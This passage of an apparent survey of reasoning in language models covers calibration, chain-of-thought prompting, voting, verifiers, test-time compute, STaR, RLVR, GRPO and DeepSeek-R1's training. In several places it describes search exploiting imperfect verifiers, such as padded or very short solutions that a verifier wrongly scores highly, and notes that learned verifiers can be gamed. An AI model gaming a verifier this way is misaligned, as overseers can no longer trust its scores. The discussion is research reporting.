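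In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the study of calibration to free-text answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. This suggests that the change of objective worsened calibration, since SFT still minimises a cross-entropy.

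Nakkiran and colleagues begin their explanation with a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of its most likely answer on all those questions would reduce the cross-entropy. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume that pre-training finds the easy adjustments, which is plausible only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how often it will give each answer. When base models worked through mathematics step by step, they could not make this estimate and became underconfident.

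Some of the lost information may be recoverable from the pre-trained model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) and *BaseCal* (2026) use it to correct the post-trained model's confidence.

A model's stated confidence is a different measure, and it can be far off. Scale, a data company, prompted models to give a confidence score with each answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1 had an average stated confidence of 93% but got 8% of the answers right. For its successor, o3, the figures were 55% and 20%. Both models had much more training than RLHF alone, so these figures don't isolate the effect of human feedback.

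Reinforcement learning can also reward caution. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer could score 1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is greater than t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.2 on average.

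## Prompted reasoning, repeated sampling and search, 2022 to 2024

From 2022, researchers got more accurate answers from models without changing their weights, by prompting them to write out their working and by sampling many answers and choosing among them. Both methods use more computation per question, and they came before developers trained models to reason at length.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

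A few-shot prompt for arithmetic usually contains questions followed by bare answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a short worked solution, or chain of thought, before each answer. They wrote eight examples by hand, used them for four of five collections of word problems, and did not train the models further. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea of intermediate steps to slightly earlier work on "scratchpads", where models wrote out intermediate computations, mainly for tasks involving programs.

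Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Performance on problems that needed a single step improved very little or got worse.

In the toy model of "What is 17 × 24?", the base model is right in 40% of the responses that show working and 29% of those that give only a number. If worked examples in the prompt eliminated the number-only responses and the quiz question and changed nothing else, the chance of a right answer would double from 0.20 to 0.40. In a real model, the examples may also change how accurate the steps are.

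Wei and colleagues tested several explanations for the gain. To see whether the extra computation in a longer response was enough, they had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. Accuracy was about the same as when the model gave only the answer. It was also about the same when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the steps do more than help it recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation before the answer helped with one- and two-step problems but not much on GSM8K. The gain seems to depend on the content of the steps and on the model being able to use them when it answers.

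Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces by LaMDA, another Google model, that ended in the right answer, and found 48 of them sound. Of 50 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 46% had only a minor mistake. Even a sound trace may not faithfully record how the network reached its answer, and they left that question open.

### Majority voting

Let r be the reasoning trace that a model writes between a question x and an answer a. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

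p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which follows a single trace by taking the most likely token at every position. That trace may not end in the answer with the highest total probability across all traces. There are too many traces to list, but a sample of them can be used to estimate which answer that is. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 traces per question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the working. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of Codex, but only from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters.

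The method assumes that correct traces reach the same answer while faulty ones reach different answers. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model gave nearly all its responses similar probabilities. Voting also requires a program that can tell whether two answers match, which rules out essays and most code.

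When the most common answer is wrong, adding more votes makes the majority vote less accurate. The toy base model gives 418 slightly more often than the correct answer, 408 (0.25 against 0.20). Its pass@16 is about 0.97, so 16 samples almost always include a right answer. But the vote converges on 418, which beats 408 about 99% of the time with 1,000 samples. After SFT, the model gives 408 with probability 0.35 and each of two wrong numbers with probability 0.30. The vote now converges on 408 because SFT split the wrong answers evenly, leaving neither wrong number more common than 408.

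### Best-of-n with a verifier

Best-of-n sampling needs a score for each response. If a program can check answers exactly, the chance of success equals pass@n. Otherwise, developers can train a network to predict whether a solution is correct. Papers from this period call such a network a verifier or an outcome reward model, but unlike an exact check, it can be wrong. To train it, developers sample solutions to problems with known answers and label each solution by whether its final answer is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that this method labels a solution as correct even if flawed reasoning reached the right answer by luck.

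Learned verifiers were effective before chain-of-thought prompting existed. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 7,500 GSM8K examples scored 35% alone and 55% when a second network of the same size chose among its answers. PaLM beat both scores without training on the task when the most common of its 40 sampled answers was used.

The table gives the chance of a right answer in the toy example under several methods. The two reward models come from the discussion of human feedback and differ only in their score for C, the wrong answer with working.

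| How the system chooses its answer | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one sample | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Best of 16, exact checker | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Best of 16, reward model that scores A at 1 and C at 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Best of 16, reward model that scores A at 1 and C at 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Majority vote, as the number of samples grows | 0 | 1 |

With the less accurate reward model, 16 samples give a much worse result than one, because they nearly always include C and the reward model picks C whenever it appears.

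### Verifiers that check each step

Suppose response C reads "17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398". A label based on the final answer marks the whole response as wrong, whereas labels for each step show that the error is in the second step. A process reward model, or process verifier, learns from step labels.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two kinds of supervision at OpenAI. They took solutions from a model based on GPT-4 and hired people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current verifier rated highly, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions selected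 this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly selected ones.

The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. If it gave C's three steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.9, C would score about 0.04. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process verifier solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both an outcome verifier and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the process verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

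The large verifiers had different training sets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process verifier instead of humans to label them. Training on step labels still gave better results than training on outcome labels. Outcome labels from the large verifier also worked better than labels based only on the final answer, because the large verifier could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. An earlier study had found little difference between process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems, which are easier to solve.

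Math-Shepherd, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), replaces expensive human step labels with estimates from sampling. A model writes N continuations from each partial solution, and the step's label is the fraction that reach the known answer. The label therefore measures the chance of finishing correctly from that point, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually repairs it later, and a valid step gets a low one if the model rarely reaches the answer from there. For search, the chance of finishing correctly is often the more useful quantity. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) similarly notes that a verifier built to judge complete solutions can fail to account for whether an unfinished one is likely to reach the correct answer. PRIME, a later method, derives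 step scores from outcome labels alone and updates the verifier as the policy changes.

Process verifiers have not proved reliable on problems unlike those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings from 2024 that they typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. OpenAI's results on exam questions are consistent with these findings, since those questions differed only modestly from the training problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also argues that a learned step verifier can be gamed, as a learned outcome verifier can.

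### How far repeated sampling goes

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how pass@k, which they call coverage, grows with the number of independent samples per problem, up to 10,000. They tested GSM8K, MATH, formal proofs, competitive programming and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real faults in software projects. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software framework, for less than a third of the price.

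Repeated sampling also helped very small models. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, got 0.27% of MATH problems right with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Since only the final answer counted, some of those successes may be guesses. No Pythia model solved any competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 samples.

For most tasks and models, coverage c after k samples roughly followed

c ≈ exp(a kᵇ)

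where a and b are fitted constants. For a single problem, the chance of having no correct sample falls exponentially, as (1 − s)ᵏ. The average over many problems falls more slowly because the hardest ones remain unsolved long after the easy ones are finished.

On MATH, the researchers had no exact checker to use in practice, and voting and reward models missed most of this gain. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. On many problems the right answer was too rare to win a vote, like 408 under the toy base model. Brown and colleagues read 105 traces from correct GSM8K answers by the same model and found valid reasoning in more than 90%, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect.

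Exact checkers also had faults. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. In the programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

### Spending a fixed budget well

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared several ways to use test-time computation, including independent sampling. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S\* on the same 500 MATH problems as Lightman and colleagues. Their first process verifier, trained on PRM800K, proved unreliable. Even best-of-n selected solutions that it had wrongly scored highly, perhaps because the labelled solutions in PRM800K came from a different model, GPT-4. They then trained another verifier on labels derived from PaLM 2-S\*'s own continuations, as in Math-Shepherd.

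In beam search, a program samples N first steps, keeps the N/M with the highest verifier scores, samples M next steps from each, and repeats. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n with few samples, but often fell below it as the number of samples grew towards 256. A more elaborate search that looked several steps ahead did worse still with the same amount of computation. Stronger search turned up more solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly, including some padded with repetitive steps and some only one or two steps long. As with the reward models of Gao and colleagues, more optimisation against an imperfect score eventually lowered accuracy.

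The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues divided questions into five difficulty levels by the model's pass@1, estimated from 2,048 samples per question. Beam search got worse with a larger budget on the two easiest levels, but consistently beat best-of-n on the third and fourth. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

They also fine-tuned a model to revise its answers, using examples in which up to four wrong attempts preceded a right one. Simple revision turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system needed a vote or a verifier to choose an answer from the whole sequence. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched or nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation,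 for example 16 samples instead of 64. But this figure excludes the 2,048 samples used to estimate difficulty, far more than the search used.

Their last experiment compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Pre-training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. A model with M times the parameters therefore costs M times as much both to train and to run. If the small model has the same total budget, it can spend

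M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its usual computation on each question, where R is the number of tokens it will generate in use divided by the number it was pre-trained on. For M = 14, this is about 258 times at R = 0.16 but only about 16 times at R = 22. The small model generally won on easy and intermediate questions and when R was low. The large one won on the hardest questions and often when R was high. Extra samples could make up for a smaller model only on problems that it already solved some of the time.

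Later work found that the best strategy also depends on the model and the verifier. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tuned the method for each combination and reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Both benchmarks use problems with short answers, so these results do not show that the small models are as capable in general. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) objects that such comparisons focus on minimising computation and neglect how well the whole system runs. For example, a user waits longer for a series of revisions than for the same number of samples drawn in parallel.

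### What written steps add to a transformer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the positions in a text at once. A single pass can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. For example, to track the order of five cups through a long series of swaps and answer immediately, a model has to combine all the swaps within its fixed layers. If it instead writes down the order after every swap, each step requires only the latest order and the next swap.

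Complexity theory makes this precise for inputs of growing length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows polynomially with n, and their gates can take majority votes. Earlier work had proved that a transformer that answers immediately stays within TC⁰, provided it stores its internal numbers with a precision of about log n bits. The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ unless that class equals a larger one, NC¹, which most theorists consider very unlikely. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different numbers of intermediate tokens add:

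| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory; no concrete problem known where these tokens help |
| About n | All problems that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cup problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, the class P |

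To prove that tokens add this much power, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with a tape, using one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine wrote and where it moved. The transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there. They also showed that a transformer that generates t tokens on an input of length n can do no more than a machine with memory of about t + log n, so it still has limits when the number of tokens grows linearly with the input. They note that a polynomial number of tokens would probably be impractical with a large model.

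Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations, with numbers taken modulo a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answers directly at every length, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. But a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out a correct derivation for any arithmetic expression, and four layers are enough for the equations. The transformer takes each token it writes as new input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the derivation.

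This also suggests why the row of dots failed. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed so far, so they add parallel computation but cannot add depth by carrying an intermediate result from one pass to the next.

The constructions rely on idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let each attention head divide its attention equally among the positions it selects, prevented a position from attending to itself, and slightly generalised the usual normalisation. Their upper limits hold without these changes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers with constant precision. Without steps, such a transformer is confined to AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰, but with T steps it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of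 results, reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. It also cites newer proofs of the minimum number of steps that particular problems require.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. An impossibility result therefore holds however well the model is trained, while a possibility result guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them. Feng and colleagues tested learning separately by training transformers on their two tasks and two others. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, whereas models trained on enough worked derivations learned the tasks and handled longer inputs than those in their training data. The web text used in pre-training is much less orderly than these derivations.

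The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not apply to 17 × 24. Even multiplication of arbitrarily long numbers is in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ limit cannot explain why GPT-3 multiplied badly. The theory explains why some long problems need written steps, but the benefit of steps on short problems must have other causes, such as what the training text made easy to learn.

### Weights, method and budget

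The statement that a language model estimates the distribution of text describes its weights. It no longer determines what a user sees once a program samples, searches and selects. Snell and colleagues write Target(θ, N, q) for the distribution of outputs on a prompt q, where N is the budget and θ stands for the settings of the method. With the weights w written out as well, the chance of an answer a is

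P(a | q; w, θ, N)

and all three of w, θ and N affect it. In the toy example, the same base model is right 97% of the time under one method and, in the limit, never under another. The vote also changes the kind of object to describe. With unlimited samples and no ties, it always returns the most probable answer, so the system computes a fixed function of the prompt although the model underneath is still random.

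A claim about what a model can do therefore needs to specify the method and the compute budget. For each budget C, for example, *SETS* (2025) searches for the settings that give the highest accuracy on a given dataset and model, then plots that accuracy against C. Developers later trained models to respond to effort settings, which makes the budget an input to the model.

### STaR: training on successful traces

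Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own sampled outputs to build some of the benefit of sampling into its weights. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts from questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Given a few-shot prompt, the model writes a reasoning trace and an answer for each question, and a program keeps the traces that reach the correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the developers give it the correct answer as a hint, and it writes a trace that leads to that answer. They then fine-tune the model on both sets of traces and repeat the process.

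Without the hints, this has a simple target distribution. If the model π is right with probability s, the kept responses follow

q(y) = π(y) / s if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The distribution of kept responses, q, resembles the optimum of RLHF, except that each response's weight is 1 or 0 instead of exp(r/β). For the toy base model, q puts 0.5 on each of A and B. Fine-tuning on the kept responses minimises the forward KL divergence from q to the model, which starts at −log s, or 1.61 for s = 0.20. The first update points in the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because a reward of 0 removes wrong responses from the gradient.

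When s is zero, no traces pass the filter and the model has nothing to train on. GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic, and *STaR* concludes that the first model must already do better than chance. On tasks with only two possible answers, guessing often succeeds, so the filter keeps many bad traces. Training only on successes can also worsen calibration, and *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this often happens when STaR improves accuracy.

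## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, September 2024 to January 2025

STaR trains a model on the traces that led it to right answers and discards the others. Reinforcement learning can also use the wrong answers, and it keeps sampling from the newest version of the model. Between September 2024 and January 2025, developers announced the first widely known reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The best-documented ones learned from questions whose answers a program can check.

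### OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The main test was AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a number. With one attempt at each question from the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74.4%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o.

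OpenAI published two plots of AIME accuracy against computation, both on a logarithmic scale. In the first, accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. In the second, accuracy rose as the model used more computation on each question. Both plots show accuracy for single answers, so the second curve does not come from voting over many samples.

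Sampling many answers and selecting among them could still improve o1's results. A vote over 64 samples raised its AIME score to 83.3%, and choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, the vote raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. A version with extra programming training attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points using a procedure to select the submissions, and would have averaged 156 with random selection.

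OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training questions or the reward used to train o1. It also hid the raw traces from users, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes it as implicit search. On this account, o1 would try an approach, check it and abandon it within a single trace, whereas beam search uses a separate program to expand and drop branches. This fits OpenAI's description of a model that learns to correct mistakes and change approach, but OpenAI released no evidence that could confirm or rule it out.

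The gains were uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, found that o1 achieved only modest scores on it. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early release, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

### Tülu 3 and the objective

This kind of training got its name two months later from *Tülu 3*, an open project at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, then added a last stage they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, the model earned a reward only if a program confirmed that its response was correct. The data they released for it covers grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints.

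For the 405-billion-parameter model, the stages had these effects:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code, pass@10) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Average over all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The largest gain was on MATH, but more than a third of it made up for performance lost in preference training. Used this way, RLVR was a modest final training step for an otherwise conventional assistant.

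The objective looks like that of RLHF with a verifier in place of the reward model. Let v(x, y) be 1 if the final answer in response y to question x is correct, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

J(π) = E[v(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over training questions and the policy's own responses. Without the penalty, J is simply pass@1 on the training questions. Pass@1 is a sum over all the traces that could lead to the right answer, so training can raise it by making useful traces more likely or by making the right answer more likely after a given trace. The objective places no condition on the trace itself.

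Because the reward takes only two values, the optimum under a KL penalty simply multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of different right responses unchanged. In the toy model of "What is 17 × 24?", the base model is right with probability 0.20. The optimum raises this to 0.65 at β = 0.5 and to more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. C, the wrong answer with convincing working that did well under the reward model, falls from 0.15 to 0.07 at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model's distribution with the wrong responses removed, which is also the distribution that STaR's filter produces without hints.

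The two right responses, A and B, stay equally likely at this optimum, although only A shows its working. Training can still favour showing working, because the network learns from many questions and what it learns on one affects its responses to others. In the toy base model, responses with working are right more often than bare numbers. If similar differences hold on other questions, a network that learns to write out its working will earn more reward, even though the working itself earns none.

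### What a program can check

Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives two typical tasks. When the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a program compares its final answer with 77. When the model is asked to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and checks that the tenth number is 55. An explanation of opportunity cost in economics can't be checked this way, because its clarity and completeness are matters of judgement.

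The best-documented collection of tasks from this period belongs to DeepSeek, a Chinese company. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 real software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them. The multiple-choice questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full reward up to a quarter of the time.

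Even for code, a reliable verifier takes work to build. The contest websites did not publish their hidden tests, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated new tests for 7,655 problems. The developers threw out tests that gave wrong results on submissions known to be correct, then kept a selection of the rest that caught submissions known to be wrong.

### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) seven months before o1. PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy, and it is especially hard to train for long traces, since the model may later reject what it wrote at the start. GRPO instead compares several responses to the same question:

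1. Sample a group of G responses from the current policy.
2. Score each response, giving rewards v₁ to v_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (vᵢ − mean) / std. Every token in response i gets the advantage Aᵢ.
4. Update the weights with PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group.

Suppose the toy base model answers eight times, producing A, B and C once each, D twice and E three times. Only A and B are right, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The right responses have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the wrong ones −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of A and B more likely and every token of the other six responses less likely, until clipping takes effect. Even the correct first step in C, 17 × 20 = 340, becomes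 less likely, because the verifier checked only the final number.

The advantages depend only on how many of the eight responses are right:

| Right responses out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal about correctness. The toy base model would produce eight wrong answers about 17% of the time. On a question that it solves once in a hundred attempts, this would happen 92% of the time.

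GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. PPO, as used for language models, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token. Guo and colleagues argue that these penalties add up over a long response and may discourage the model from writing one. GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the training loss:

π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

This is never negative, and its average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL divergence from policy to reference.

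*DeepSeekMath* also relates GRPO to simpler methods, all of which update the model with an average of log-probability gradients, each weighted by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct samples uses 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones, while GRPO can also use negative values. The methods also differ in where their samples come from. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on correct samples from the current policy at first performed about as well as fine-tuning on samples from the original model, but clearly better later in training. By then the policy had changed, and the original model's samples no longer represented what the policy would write.

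The *DeepSeekMath* run used a learned reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 51.7% on MATH. Neither GRPO nor the idea of rewarding correct answers was new when reasoning models appeared.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models with their weights. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning. The developers suspected that human examples, which often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to an answer, would restrict what the model tried. Using a short template, DeepSeek instructed the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward was the sum of a score for correctness and a score for following this format.

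The run had 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions and 16 responses per question. During training, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over multiple attempts reached 86.7%. On the easier levels of MATH, accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

Responses grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. In one trace from the middle of training, it interrupts an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait.", remarks on an "aha moment" and rechecks its steps. Guo and colleagues found a five- to sevenfold increase in reflective words such as "mistake", "however" and "check". "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after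 step 8,000.

However, part of the surge in "wait" may simply be due to longer responses, which have room for more reflective words. The surge came at around step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to that change.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese in the same trace, probably because its base model had trained mostly on those two languages. It also scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, while the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1%. R1-Zero's reward covered only correctness and tags, so it did not directly encourage the model to write readably, keep to one language or follow other instructions.

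The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to its base model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and with that value, the formula for the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. InstructGPT's training used the same reference model throughout.

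### From R1-Zero to R1

R1, the second model, was meant for users. DeepSeek built it in four stages:

1. For a cold start, the developers sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept correct and readable ones, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style. They fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand of these.
2. They trained the result with GRPO on reasoning tasks. An extra reward equalled the share of words in the trace that were in the target language.
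3. They sampled new responses from this model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning used verifiers for reasoning tasks and, in the last 400 steps, reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | Codeforces rating |
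|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 1444 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 1534 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 1687 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 1746 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 2029 |

The cold start left the model 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept reasoning traces in one language but slightly worsened coding performance.

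*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the third stage as further training of the model from the second. According to DeepSeek's appendix, however, both rounds of fine-tuning started from V3-Base. If so, the later model did not inherit the weights from the first round of reinforcement learning and benefited from that round only by training on sampled text. It still did better on AIME than the model that had written the reasoning examples, so imitating a filtered sample was enough to reproduce what reinforcement learning had achieved.

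The conversational tone of R1's traces also came from the cold start. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, but the developers chose cold-start examples that used "I" because users found them more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead people to trust the model too much, and say that it mainly reflects the developers' design choices.

On recent mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% of problems using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% using about 711 tokens per problem. Voting over 16 GPT-4o samples used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved GPT-4o's score, so voting alone could not close the gap. This is not a controlled comparison of long traces with voting, because the two models differ in much more than their training for reasoning. Worked examples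 in the prompt, which had helped earlier models a lot, consistently made R1 worse.

AIME 2024 took place before the July 2024 cutoff of the base model's training data, so the data could have included its questions. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test questions, but admits that this cannot catch paraphrases. On the 2025 exam, held after the cutoff, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so contamination is unlikely to explain much of R1's 2024 score.

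### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, but did not apply reinforcement learning to them. To test whether reinforcement learning could have replaced the examples, DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

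| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

At 32 billion parameters, imitating the larger model worked much better than reinforcement learning. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the larger model. The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on AIME but was well behind on science and code, so distillation had not made it better than GPT-4o overall.

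### What DeepSeek tried without success

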